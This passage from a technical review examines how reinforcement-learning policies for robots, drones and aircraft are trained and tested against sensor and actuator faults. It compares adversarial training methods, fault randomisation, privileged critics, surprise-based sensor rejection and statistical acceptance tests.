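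An adversary with a limit on each step's error can still repeat the same error, so the errors need not be independent. For the lane vehicle, the worst choice is an error of $\varepsilon$ in the same direction at every step, which is a constant bias. The set of allowed errors therefore includes small biases, slow drift within the limit, and small common-cause errors that affect every sensor at once. The standard noise test includes none of these.

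Their method, SA-PPO, adds a penalty to proximal policy optimisation (PPO). At each state in the training data, the program looks for the permitted false state that would change the policy's action most, and penalises the size of that change. A theorem motivates this by limiting the loss of return to

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\, R_{\max}\, D,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in one step and $D$ measures how much a false state can change the policy's action probabilities, from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor in front of $R_{\max} D$ is about 19,800. Two discounted returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$, so the theorem is informative only if $D$ is below about 1%. It is a good reason to use the penalty but a weak guarantee.

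On the humanoid, ordinary PPO scored 5271 without errors and 5648 with random errors inside the limit, but only 884 under the strongest attack, a weakness that a random-noise test would not have revealed. SA-PPO scored 6624 without errors and 6074 under its strongest attack.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, then trained the adversary by reinforcement learning, with the policy's reward as its loss. On a four-legged robot, SA-PPO scored 3412 under the strongest earlier attack and 2511 under the learned adversary. The measured value of $c$ is therefore an estimate, and a better adversary may show that it was too high.

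They also trained policies together with such an adversary. For HalfCheetah, with a limit of 0.15, the results were:

| Training | No errors | Strongest attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary PPO | 7117 | −660 |
| SA-PPO | 3632 | 3028 |
| PPO with memory (LSTM) | 5609 | −886 |
| LSTM with learned adversary and penalty | 6157 | 4806 |

Attacks barely changed SA-PPO's reward, but without them it earned about half as much as ordinary PPO. The last policy avoided most of this loss of reward. Its memory probably helped, because the problem becomes partially observable once the adversary's behaviour is fixed. But memory without adversarial training gave no protection.

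### An adversary with a share of the command

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, gave the adversary partial control of the actuators instead. In their *probabilistic* version, the adversary's action replaces the policy's with probability $\alpha$ at each step. In their *noisy* version, the robot executes a mixture of the policy's command $a$ and the adversary's command $\bar{a}$:

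$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\bar{a}.$$

They tried values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2 and settled on 0.1.

The formula determines which actuator faults the noisy version covers. With commands between $-1$ and $1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can reduce a full-torque command to 0.8, so the noisy version covers a motor that has lost up to 20% of its effectiveness. It covers a motor at half strength only for commands up to a quarter of full torque, and a dead motor only for commands up to about a ninth.

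Covering a dead motor at every command takes $\alpha = 0.5$. But then the adversary can answer each command with its opposite, and the two cancel out. It can do this to all six of HalfCheetah's joints at once, because nothing in the formula limits how many joints it affects. To be safe against one dead motor, the policy would have to run without any torque. For a valve that jams fully open when the command is to close it, $\alpha$ has to be 1, and the policy no longer controls anything. (A policy that randomises its commands can partly escape the cancellation, and Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy in the noisy version may have to be random.)

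The probabilistic version allows larger errors but makes them brief. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the chance that the adversary controls ten steps in a row is one in ten billion, so a motor that stays dead has almost no influence on training. The adversary can still push in the same direction whenever it has control, which on average resembles a weak steady force.

Tessler and colleagues tested their policies with changed body masses and with random actions replacing some of the policy's own. On most tasks, both versions of their adversarial training did better than the ordinary algorithm even without disturbances, so adversarial training doesn't always reduce performance. The exception was balancing a pole, where the probabilistic version did worse. They suggest that the adversary may have been too strong for that task, or that the settings they had tuned on the hopper may not have suited it.

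### Disturbances that cannot change quickly

To avoid making policies too cautious, Liang and colleagues limit both the disturbance $p_t$ and its change from one step to the next:

$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad \|p_{t+1} - p_t\| \le \bar\varepsilon.$$

They usually set $\bar\varepsilon = \varepsilon/5$, so a disturbance needs at least five steps to grow from zero to its maximum and ten to reverse completely. A constant bias satisfies the second condition because it does not change. If $\bar\varepsilon$ is $2\varepsilon$ or more, the condition has no effect.

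The lane vehicle shows that a policy with memory can do better when errors are known to persist. Suppose its sensor is perfect and a push of at most $s$ acts at each step. With the original controller, the vehicle can end up $10s$ off-centre whether or not the push can change quickly, because the worst push is a constant one. Now suppose the controller also calculates the previous push from its last two readings and subtracts it from the next command. A constant push then causes no lasting offset. The largest offset is $1.3s$ if the push can change by at most $s/5$ per step, and $2s$ if it can change freely.

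Liang and colleagues' training method, GRAD, keeps a collection of policies and a collection of adversaries. It records how each policy performs against each adversary and computes an equilibrium, which is a mixture of policies and a mixture of adversaries where neither side could do better by changing only its own mixture. It then trains a new policy against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of policies, adds both to the collections, and repeats. This gives the policy less opportunity to specialise against a single opponent.

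GRAD was tested on five simulated robots, with new adversaries trained against each finished policy. Under coupled attacks on the observations, its reported average performance was 45% above that of the strongest earlier method. When the adversary disturbed the humanoid's actions, GRAD's lead was 40% with coupling and 17% without. It also led when the adversary disturbed both observations and actions.

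Some of GRAD's lead may come from longer training. It trained for 10 million steps on the three easier robots and 20 million on the other two, while one family of competing methods trained for 2 million or 10 million, depending on the task. GRAD's training took about 20 to 40 hours on one graphics processor.

For an earlier method called WocaR-PPO, they found that the attack became less damaging as they relaxed the coupling. This couldn't happen with perfect adversaries, because every coupled disturbance also satisfies the ordinary limit, so the worst coupled disturbance can't be worse than the worst uncoupled one. They explain that a smaller set is easier to search, so the adversary finds stronger attacks in it. That seems right, and it means that the uncoupled attacks had missed the worst case. For someone worried about faults, this may be the best argument for coupling, because it directs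 the search towards lasting errors that an unrestricted adversary could have chosen but didn't find.

### Coupled errors and a safety budget

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, bring coupling into constrained reinforcement learning. Their limit on the change per step grows with the size of the previous disturbance:

$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar\varepsilon_t, \qquad \bar\varepsilon_t = \bar\varepsilon_{t-1} + \beta\,\|p_{t-1}\|,$$

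where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and the adversary holds its error at the maximum $\varepsilon$. After at most 20 steps the limit reaches $2\varepsilon$, and the adversary can change the error as abruptly as it likes. While there is no error, however, the limit doesn't grow. A sensor that has worked perfectly for 500 steps therefore still can't fail suddenly, unless the starting limit already allowed it. This is an odd rule for faults, since sudden failure of a healthy part is common.

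During training, a neural network estimates the highest cost that could follow if a false reading led the policy to its most costly action at each step. The safety budget applies to this estimate. The estimate considers every false reading within $\varepsilon$, whether or not it satisfies the coupling, so in principle it covers sudden errors of that size too. (The published training formula takes the lowest future cost instead of the highest, which contradicts the definition and is probably a misprint.)

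Two further conditions limit the correlation between successive rewards and prevent abrupt changes in their distribution. Both conditions are meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict, which does not matter when the problem is a broken sensor.

The tests used a simulated ball and car. In the Circle tasks, the robot follows a path around a hazard, and in the Run tasks, it moves fast between two boundaries. The table gives reward and cost per episode, averaged over 50 episodes and ten training runs. The standard method is PPO with an adjustable weight on the cost. The uncoupled attack's only objective is to maximise the cost.

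| Task | Standard, no attack | Standard, coupled attack | TCRL, no attack | TCRL, coupled attack | TCRL, uncoupled attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ball-Circle | 808, cost 7.8 | 631, cost 75.4 | 669, cost 0 | 709, cost 3.8 | 754, cost 15.6 |
| Ball-Run | 1132, cost 4.6 | 1058, cost 241.5 | 1032, cost 0 | 1155, cost 1.6 | 1155, cost 6.6 |
| Car-Circle | 175, cost 0.2 | 151, cost 2.7 | 161, cost 0 | 177, cost 2.4 | 178, cost 7.6 |
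| Car-Run | 814, cost 0 | 684, cost 30.8 | 760, cost 0 | 900, cost 0.2 | 862, cost 0.7 |

TCRL greatly reduced the cost under the coupled attack on three of the four tasks, but only slightly on Car-Circle. Without an attack, its reward was a modest 7% to 17% lower than the standard method's.

But the coupled attack was not the worst case for TCRL, because the uncoupled attack caused a higher cost on every task. The coupled attacker was meant mainly to lower the reward, with less weight on raising the cost, yet TCRL's reward rose under its attack on all four tasks. On these totals, the attacker would have come closer to its goal by not altering the observations. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher rewards to TCRL's caution, which gives up some reward in normal operation. Even so, an attack that increases the reward is weak evidence about how the policy would behave under a harmful lasting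 error.

### Faults outside the set

Most serious sensor faults cause errors far larger than the limits usually placed on the adversary. Suppose the sensor on one of HalfCheetah's knees freezes at a random moment. If the knee angle is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, the frozen value typically differs from a later true value by about 1.4, over nine times the limit of 0.15. If the sensor drops out and the software substitutes the average angle, the typical error is 1, nearly seven times the limit.

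Suppose an aircraft's angle of attack has a standard deviation of 3° in normal flight. A limit of 0.15 standard deviations then permits an error of less than half a degree. The 21° bias on Lion Air flight 610 was constant, so it would have satisfied any limit on how much the error changes over time, but it was far larger than half a degree.

Raising the adversary's limit to include such faults usually raises it for every sensor at once. An adversary that can shift all 17 of HalfCheetah's readings by 1.5 standard deviations or more can hide most of what the runner is doing. The safest response is to ignore the sensors, as the oscillators of Raffin and colleagues do, and accept a much slower runner. A pole on a cart falls over without feedback, so there may be no acceptable policy against such an adversary.

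Training against an adversary can make a policy too cautious, or fail, even when the adversary can make only small changes. In the 2020 study, a hopper policy trained without SA-PPO's penalty, and with its readings attacked in half of the training steps, scored 174 when tested without an attack. Ordinary PPO scored 3168. In the 2021 study, the strongest version of the penalty reduced the hopper's score without an attack to 1436.

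The closest test of a lasting actuator fault is in an appendix by Liang and colleagues. They limited the range of HalfCheetah's back actuator to 0.5, and GRAD's reward fell from 6047 to 1369, a loss of 77%. Two versions of a method designed for changes in a robot's physics scored lower, at 1143 and 768. Changes in joint stiffness reduced GRAD's reward by 23% on the hopper and 4% on the walker. So adversarial training carried over to some lasting changes it hadn't specifically included, but gave little protection against the limited actuator.

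Coupling also excludes faults that begin suddenly. This matters little for a small bias, because the adversary can reach the same error within five steps, or a quarter of a second on HalfCheetah. But when a motor dies at full torque, the change is both too large and too fast to be in the set. A designer could allow one jump of any size per episode, with slow changes before and after it.

The coupled set also leaves out ordinary sensor noise. If the errors in a single reading are independent from step to step and spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, successive errors differ by more than $\varepsilon/5$ at 81% of steps. GRAD's good results against uncoupled attacks are therefore important evidence that its policies can handle fast errors too.

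### A limit needs no list

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody can list every fault. Tessler and colleagues say a major advantage of their approach is that it needs only the number $\alpha$, whereas standard robust methods need a distribution over models or disturbances. They acknowledge that, in exchange, it can't handle every kind of worst-case disturbance.

The argument for adversarial training is strongest for small errors. A list of faults may never include a slightly bent mount, a motor that has lost 5% of its torque or a small inaccuracy in the simulator, but an adversary with a modest limit on its strength covers them, alone or together. Such errors are probably far more common than dead motors.

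Training against a worst-case adversary is a weaker substitute for a fault model when the faults are large. A list of known faults would have missed the one on Qantas flight 72, but so would an adversary whose changes to the readings were limited to an ordinary size. If the adversary could change every reading at every step by enough to produce the false angle-of-attack values, the readings would have held almost no usable information for flying the aircraft.

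Designers can reduce the problem by basing the adversary's limits on how a particular sensor fails, as Zongo and Wei did when they allowed large errors in their drones' positions but none in the headings.

A designer can also let the adversary disable any one motor completely, but only one. The policy then has five working joints on HalfCheetah instead of none, so the problem may be solvable. But the designer now has to decide how many parts can fail together, how suddenly they fail and whether they can recover. A fault model requires the same decisions, but it uses probabilities instead of an adversary to choose the faults. For large faults, the designer therefore still needs a list of possible faults, and can either let an adversary choose from it or train the policy on faults drawn from it at random.

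## How do policies learn to cope with faults that last?

To train a policy on a list of faults, a program picks one at random at the start of each simulated episode. It applies the fault immediately or after a random number of steps, and leaves it in place until the episode ends. This is domain randomisation, but it varies faults instead of masses or friction values. The policy gets long stretches of practice with each fault, which it wouldn't get from noise that changes at every step.

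In most designs, the finished policy doesn't receive the fault mode as an input, so it has to rely on indirect evidence. For an actuator, the best evidence is the gap between commanded and observed motion. If a policy commands a robot's knee to bend by 10 degrees and the knee bends by only 5, the motor may be weak, or the foot may have hit a stone. If the shortfall continues over the next few strides, a weak motor becomes the better explanation.

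### Passive and active fault tolerance

Control engineers worked on component faults long before reinforcement learning, and they divide their methods into two families. A *passive* fault-tolerant controller has a fixed design that is robust enough to work under a range of faults without identifying which one has occurred. This avoids the risk of misdiagnosis, but the same design has to suit both healthy and faulty hardware. An *active* controller includes a module that diagnoses the fault, and it can then adjust its settings to that particular fault, provided that the diagnosis is correct and arrives in time.

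*Learn-to-Recover* (Fei, Tu and colleagues, Purdue University, 2020) compared a learned policy for a quadcopter with one controller of each kind. The study left the drone's ordinary autopilot in place and trained a small network without memory to adjust its four motor commands. In three quarters of the five-second training episodes, the simulator replaced one motor signal or sensor reading with a random constant value. The other episodes had no fault. The reward depended on the drone's true position, so the policy gained nothing by acting as if a false reading were true.

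The table gives the typical sideways error (root mean square) in simulated ten-second flights, in millimetres. Each number is an average over five flights.

| Fault | Active | Passive | Learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor stuck at 75% throttle | 1,034 | 83 | 20 |
| Motor stuck at 80% throttle | 4,160 | 1,049 | 13 |
| Motor signal reduced by 10% | 9 | 6 | 71 |
| Roll angle wrong by 32° | 10,646 | 12,148 | 48 |
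| Position wrong by 500 mm | 477 | 1,363 | 69 |

The learned policy did best when a motor stopped responding. The drone needs 71% of full thrust to hover, so a motor stuck at 80% pushes too hard, and the controller can't reduce its thrust. The policy learned to let the drone spin about a nearly constant axis, which kept it in place. But the passive controller did much better with a slightly weak motor, because the motor still responded and the controller could adapt to a constant loss. The learned policy had trained only on faults that replaced a motor's signal, not on faults that weakened it.

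With the position fault, the active controller's drone moved up to 503 mm from the target, almost exactly the size of the false offset, just as the lane vehicle would. The learned policy kept the drone within 74 mm. Fei and colleagues attribute this to the drone's other measurements, such as its tilt, but these can't show where the drone started. The policy may also have learned to discount large position errors, because it trained only by hovering over one point. If so, it might respond too weakly when a gust really did move the drone half a metre.

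The comparison is somewhat unfair to the active controller, which had no spare sensors, so it could detect a false roll angle but not replace it. The real flights also covered only mild faults, to avoid damaging the drone in a small laboratory. With one motor held at 73% throttle, the drone kept its sideways position but lost height and could not control its heading.

### Policies that receive the fault as an input

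An active controller can also be a neural network, if something else diagnoses the fault. In *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Marquis and Farhood (2026) trained policies to fly a small simulated aircraft along winding paths. In episodes with a fault, the rudder or one of the two ailerons jammed, either from the start or at a random time. It jammed in the centre or at 25% or 50% of its maximum deflection to either side. The researchers left out larger angles because the aircraft might not have enough control left to follow the path. Every episode also had wind, turbulence and Gaussian noise on all the sensors.

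The policy received six numbers that gave, for each surface, whether it had jammed and at what angle. The simplest way to use them is to add them to the observation. But then training on rudder faults and training on aileron faults adjust the same network weights, sometimes in opposite directions. Marquis and Farhood compared this plain design with a *hypernetwork*, a second small network that takes the six numbers and adjusts the first one. In the version called FiLM, a layer of the main network computes

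$$h' = \tanh\big(p \odot (Wh + b) + q\big),$$

where $h$ is the layer's input, $W$ and $b$ are its usual weights, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The scales $p$ and shifts $q$ come from the hypernetwork, so a jammed rudder can change how the policy responds to every other reading.

With a jammed rudder, the average distance from the path was 4.3 metres for the plain design and 2.6 metres for the best FiLM policy. The difference was much larger when the rudder fluttered between positions for up to ten seconds, a fault that was absent from training. The averages were then 30.5 and 7.7 metres, and the worst errors in the whole test were 160 and 27 metres. The plain design failed even though both policies received the rudder's correct position at every step.

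These figures are for the best policy of each type, and the advantage depended on how the hypernetwork was designed. The learning algorithm also trains a *critic*, a network that predicts the return and plays no part in flying the aircraft. For the best FiLM policy, the hypernetwork adjusted the critic too. Without that adjustment, the average error with a jammed rudder was 5.3 metres, worse than for the plain design. A second type of hypernetwork performed well at most sizes, but at one intermediate size its peak errors under flutter exceeded 150 metres.

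Marquis and Farhood assume that a diagnosis module supplies the six numbers correctly and without delay. This is reasonable for a jammed rudder, because a position sensor on the rudder would show that it has stopped moving. A biased gyroscope would be harder to diagnose, because there is usually no second sensor to check it against. If the module reported a fault in a healthy aircraft, the hypernetwork would change the aircraft's control, which could be dangerous. The simulations included no wrong diagnoses, and the researchers have yet to test the policies in flight.

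### Giving the fault only to the critic

The simulator always has a record of the fault, and the robot doesn't use the critic after training. A designer can therefore include the fault in the critic's input even if no sensor on the real robot could measure it.

Suppose a robot earns 100 points in a healthy episode and 30 in one with four dead thrusters, and half of the episodes have this fault. A critic that doesn't receive the fault as an input predicts 65 every time. If the robot tries a better manoeuvre in a faulty episode and earns 40, the result is 25 below the prediction, so the learner makes the manoeuvre less likely. A critic that does receive the fault predicts 30, so the same result is 10 above the prediction and the manoeuvre becomes more likely. Over enough episodes the first learner's mistakes would tend to average out, but they make learning slower and less reliable.

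*Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* tests this idea on a simulated platform that floats above a flat floor and has eight thrusters and a reaction wheel. The platform has to travel up to 3 metres to a goal and stay within 5 cm of it for 50 steps. At the start of each training episode, the simulator chose up to four thrusters and made each weak, dead or jammed open. The maximum number of faults rose gradually from zero to four during the first tenth of training. The table gives the success rate with four faulty thrusters, measured over 5,120 test episodes for each of three training runs.

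| Policy | Critic receives the fault | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With memory | No | 4.0% |
| Without memory | Yes | 66.4% |
| With memory | Yes | 70.2% |
| With memory, and receives the fault itself | Not specified | 82.4% |

The critic accounted for most of the improvement, and memory added less than four percentage points. The policy therefore doesn't seem to work mainly by identifying the fault. In the older terms, it is closer to passive fault tolerance, because it has learned responses that suit many faults. If a jammed valve pushes the platform to the left, the position error grows, and the policy can respond to that error by pushing right, whichever valve is jammed.

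The size of the effect is uncertain. A plain baseline without memory succeeded in 4.8% of episodes, but the study describes it as trained without faults in one place and with them in another. Only the comparison between the two policies with memory clearly isolates the critic's effect. Even in that comparison, the policies without an informed critic varied widely between training runs, so unstable training may explain part of their failure.

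The type of fault mattered too. With four faulty thrusters, the policy with memory succeeded in 96.2% of episodes if the thrusters were weak, 72.7% if they were jammed open and 52.2% if they were dead. The policy that received the fault information directly succeeded in 80.1% of episodes with dead thrusters. So about 20% of these episodes failed even with a perfect diagnosis, and the lack of one lowered the success rate by another 28 percentage points. All of these results come from simulation.

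### Estimating what each joint can still do

Zhang and colleagues gave their policy an estimate of each joint's strength from a network trained on the true values. They compared this policy with one trained on a healthy robot and one trained with the same faults but without the estimate. The walking scores below are returns, and the arm scores are success rates.

| Task with weak joints | Trained healthy | Practised with faults | Practised, with estimate |
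| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker, walking | 633 | 642 | 776 |
| Cassie, flat ground | 14.9 | 16.9 | 52.1 |
| Arm, stacking cubes | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |
| Arm, opening a drawer | 59.6% | 64.8% | 72.6% |

Practice with faults helped surprisingly little on these tasks, and most of the improvement came from adding the estimate. When the researchers replaced the list of values for each joint with a single number for the whole robot, performance fell to 82% of the full method's. On Cassie, however, the full method failed to beat the policy trained on a healthy robot in about 16% of the fault conditions. The averages cover almost only faulty robots, so they don't show how much the method worsens a healthy robot's performance.

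In the thruster study, by contrast, a version that explicitly estimated all the fault values, so that an operator could read them, succeeded 11 percentage points less often than the policy with memory. Perhaps the informed critic had already provided most of the benefit of such estimates.

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani et al., 2026) avoids using the true fault values even in training. It trains a small policy to correct the commands of a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The large model itself is left unchanged. Its commands range from −1 to 1, and the small policy can change each by at most 0.1. The corrections start at zero, so training begins from the large model's original behaviour.

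The arm is a Franka Panda with seven joints, one more than it needs to control the position and orientation of its gripper, so it can often work around one locked joint, although some movements become impossible. For each joint, an encoder network receives the last 16 steps of commands and motion, and the direction in which that joint currently moves the gripper. The encoder learns mainly by helping to predict how far the joints and the gripper will actually move. The robot's sensors measure this movement, so nobody has to label the faults.

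All seven joints share one encoder, so anything it learns about locking from one joint's data can apply to the others. To test this, the researchers locked only the first, fifth, sixth and seventh joints in training, then locked the third in testing. They ran 300 test episodes per condition on each of 28 simulated tasks, such as putting a plate in a drawer. The table gives success rates.

| Method | Healthy arm | Joints locked in training | Third joint locked |
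| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No correction | 91.4% | 41.6% | 24.8% |
| Conventional redistribution of motion | 81.6% | 61.3% | 32.9% |
| Learned, one encoder for the whole arm | 88.1% | 73.8% | 41.9% |
| CAPABLE | 90.8% | 86.7% | 59.3% |

CAPABLE more than doubled the success rate with the third joint locked and barely reduced the healthy arm's performance. A competing method that received both the true fault and the goal positions scored only 3.5 points higher with that joint locked. On a smaller set of eight tasks, CAPABLE's advantage over a single encoder of the same size also held for all six joints that the researchers left out of training in turn.

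Memory mattered much more here than on the floating platform. A version without history succeeded in 39.4% of episodes with the third joint locked, about 20 percentage points below the full method, possibly because a locked joint changes the direction in which a command moves the gripper. The policy must then know which joint has locked to choose a useful correction. The critics in CAPABLE receive no fault values, so giving the critic that information isn't always necessary either.

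Khoshnazar and colleagues trained the policy only on locked joints, but also tested it on other faults of the third joint. With added friction or damping, it beat the single encoder by about 12 points. It was slightly behind with a weak motor (62.3% against 64.1%) and further behind with a restricted range of motion (48.2% against 54.7%), though in both cases it still did much better than the uncorrected model. The Purdue policy, which had trained on stuck motors, also did relatively badly with a weak one. Practice with the most severe version of a fault is evidently not always the best preparation for milder versions, so training should include both severe and mild faults.

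CAPABLE is also the only one of the 2026 designs described here with results from a real robot. The researchers trained the correction in simulation and transferred it to a physical Panda, where software held one joint still. CAPABLE succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 13 of 30 for the single encoder. With the third joint locked, the results were 7 of 10 and 4 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. A software lock is also simpler than a real failure, in which a damaged joint might slip or vibrate.

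### Ignoring a sensor that contradicts the model

The methods for weak and locked joints assume the sensors work and look for faults in the actuators. To cope with a faulty sensor, the policy needs another source of information to compare the sensor's readings with. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses the predictions of a *world model*, a network that has learned how the environment normally changes.

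Their main experiments use DreamerV3, which keeps a running summary $h$ of past observations and actions. From $h$ it predicts a probability distribution $p(z \mid h)$ for the current hidden state $z$. When a new observation $x$ arrives, it revises the prediction to $q(z \mid h, x)$. The size of the revision is the *surprise*,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z \mid h, x)\;\|\;p(z \mid h)\,\big],$$

which is zero if the observation changes nothing and grows as the two distributions move apart.

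If there are several sensors, the method calculates the surprise for each separately. It then blanks them out one after another, starting with the most surprising, and acts on the combination with the lowest surprise. During training, it blanks out sensors at random so the model learns to work with those that remain.

The surprise method was tested in Safety Gymnasium, which simulates robots navigating among hazards, and CARLA, which simulates a car driving through a town. The tests corrupted the images with Gaussian noise, glare, brightness jitter, blocked areas or delay. The method was compared with an unmodified DreamerV3, one trained with Gaussian noise, and one trained with random blanking but without a way to choose which sensors to ignore. In CARLA, up to five sensors failed at once. The surprise method generally kept the highest reward, and under Gaussian noise it did about as well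 as the agent trained with that noise. At least one sensor always remained intact, so these tests don't cover a common-cause fault that affects every sensor.

All the methods had difficulty with delay. A delayed image of a road still looks like a road, so it may cause little surprise. Each reading from a slowly drifting sensor differs only slightly from the last, so drift would probably be hard to detect too.

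With a single camera, the car has no other sensor to turn to. The method then rejects any image that the model reconstructs unusually badly, and the car drives on the model's predictions until an acceptable image arrives. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other ways of deciding which images to reject. One was the surprise measure, and the other was a classifier trained on 200,000 images with and without Gaussian noise. These are the average driving scores on a four-lane road, with three quarters of the images corrupted:

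| Corruption | Classifier trained on Gaussian noise | Surprise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 572 | 242 |
| Blocked areas | 484 | 276 |
| Colour fringes | −188 | 106 |
| Brightness jitter | −466 | 72 |
| Glare | −578 | 100 |

The scores vary a lot between episodes, but the pattern is fairly clear. The detector trained on Gaussian noise was better than surprise at detecting Gaussian noise and blocked areas, but it did badly on the other three corruptions. Surprise never failed as badly.

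A quarter of the images were still good in these tests, so the car could regularly correct its predictions. If the camera stayed dark, the predictions would drift further and further from the real road. The researchers suggest that the car could use the predictions to respond cautiously, such as by pulling over.

A surprising image can also come from a rare event rather than a broken sensor. If a child runs into the road, an accurate image may differ sharply from the prediction, and ignoring it would be dangerous. A higher threshold for rejecting images reduces such false alarms but lets more faulty images through.

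### The cost to healthy hardware

False alarms can also reduce performance when nothing is wrong. In the CAPABLE experiments, the conventional method estimated which joints were responding and moved work away from the others. On a healthy arm, it lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 81.6%, probably because it treated ordinary lag in the joints as a fault. The learned correction is always active, so it has no alarm, but it could also reduce performance by correcting a healthy arm.

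A designer can reduce this harm by including more healthy episodes in training, but the policy then gets less practice with faults. CAPABLE normally takes 10% of its training data from healthy episodes. When Khoshnazar and colleagues raised this to about 38%, success with a healthy arm rose from 90.8% to 92.3%, while success with the joints locked in training fell from 86.7% to 71.5%.

If all failures are equally serious, the better mixture depends on how common faults are. With these numbers, the larger share of healthy data gives a higher average success rate as long as fewer than about 9% of episodes have a locked joint. Most working robots are presumably well below that. But the 1.5-point gain on a healthy arm is close to the variation between training runs, while the 15-point loss with a locked joint is much larger. A designer who cares about faults therefore has good reason to accept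 a slightly lower success rate on a healthy arm.

### How quickly does a policy respond to a new fault?

A fault that begins during a task gives the policy less time to respond. In the thruster study, the researchers also tested a platform that started healthy, then damaged four of its thrusters at step 100 of 400. The success rate of the policy with memory was 64.7%, down from 70.2% when the fault was present from the start. The policy that received information about the fault directly didn't have to identify it, but its success rate fell slightly more, from 82.4% to 75.5%. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from having to recover mid-manoeuvre with less time left.

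A version that received a stored history of 32 observations did much worse, dropping from 64.4% to 49.2%. The study attributes this to the time needed to fill the history with observations of the new fault. Another possible reason is that faults in training always began with the episode, so the policy had never received a history that mixed observations from before and after a fault. Training with faults that begin midway, as Marquis and Farhood did, would help show which explanation is right.

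Policies can also succeed more often when a fault starts late. CAPABLE succeeded in 72.4% of episodes when the third joint locked partway through, compared with 59.3% when it was locked from the start. The uncorrected model's success rate rose even more, from 24.8% to 50.4%, because the arm had already done part of its work before the fault. A high success rate with late faults is therefore weak evidence that a policy recognises them quickly.

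### Probing for a fault without causing an accident

A policy can often diagnose a fault faster by deliberately testing the suspect part. Suppose a vehicle's brakes normally slow it by 5 m/s² but may have lost half their power. Each reading from its speed sensor has an independent error, typically 0.05 m/s. If the policy brakes for a tenth of a second and compares the speed before and after, the measured change has a typical error of 0.07 m/s.

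A short test at full force slows the vehicle by 0.5 m/s if its brakes are healthy and by 0.25 m/s if they are weak. That difference is 3.5 times the measurement error, so one test is usually enough to tell them apart. At a fifth of full force, the difference is only 0.05 m/s, and telling them apart equally reliably takes 25 tests. Together, those tests slow a vehicle with healthy brakes by 2.5 m/s, five times as much as the single hard test. Each gentle test is smoother, but the full set takes longer, and the vehicle may need its brakes before the tests are complete.

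*Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (Zaccaria, Sartor and colleagues, 2024) treats this conflict as a constrained Markov decision process. The policy chooses the commands, and a separate diagnosis program estimates the fault from those commands and the system's measurements. The policy earns more reward when the estimate is closer to the true fault, which the simulator supplies during training. It also receives a separate penalty of 1 at each step where the system strays too far from its intended behaviour. The designer can therefore limit the disruption and let the policy find the most informative commands within that limit.

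Zaccaria and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of three connected water tanks and report that it coped with fault patterns that were absent from training. Experimenting on a water tank carries little risk, because a level that is briefly a little too high seldom does any harm. The limit on disruption would have to be much stricter for a vehicle or an aircraft. The limit also applies only to the expected number of violations, so it could still permit a rare test that ends in a crash.

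## How should a policy be tested against realistic faults?

A company that buys a finished policy and can't inspect its network or training program can still run the policy many times in a simulator and count the failures. *CORE-RL* turns that count into an acceptance test with a statistical certificate. Its main tests use noise that changes at every step, but the same statistics work for persistent faults.

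### What a noise certificate covers

In this test, an episode fails if the policy misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget. The test includes both conditions because a policy that does very little can appear safe when only safety violations are counted. On one task, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without exceeding a speed limit. Without noise, a policy trained with PPO exceeded its safety budget in 97.5% of episodes. With noise of 0.05 on its observations, it never exceeded the budget but failed the task in 85.7% of episodes.

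The researchers tested each policy on a grid of nine settings, with noise of 0, 0.05 or 0.10 on the observations and the same three levels on the actions. They scaled the noise to the range of each quantity and ran 10,000 episodes per setting. From $k$ failures in $N$ episodes, they calculated the Clopper-Pearson upper bound, which is the failure rate $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{N}{j}\, p^j (1-p)^{N-j} = \delta.$$

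The left side is the chance of getting $k$ or fewer failures if the true failure rate is $p$. If the true rate were above the bound, that chance would be below $\delta$. The researchers wanted 90% confidence in all nine bounds together, so they divided the remaining 10% equally among the nine settings, which gives each a $\delta$ of about 1.1%. A policy passes at a setting if the bound is at most 5%.

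The table gives results for SafetyPointGoal, a task in which a simulated robot must reach goals among hazards. It compares a policy trained with PPO to one trained with TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty for safety violations. Each entry is the failure rate, followed by its upper bound.

| Gaussian noise | PPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.6% (11.3%) | 2.9% (3.3%) |
| Actions 0.10 | 10.4% (11.1%) | 3.0% (3.4%) |
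| Observations 0.05 | 29.0% (30.0%) | 38.9% (40.0%) |
| Observations 0.10 | 45.8% (47.0%) | 67.4% (68.5%) |
| Both 0.10 | 47.9% (49.1%) | 68.2% (69.2%) |

PPO fails in every setting, even without noise. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy passes and is much safer than PPO as long as its observations are accurate, but it is less safe than PPO once they are noisy. A good result in one setting is therefore a poor guide to results in other settings.

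Each policy came from a single training run. That is enough for a buyer who will use that exact policy, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm is better.

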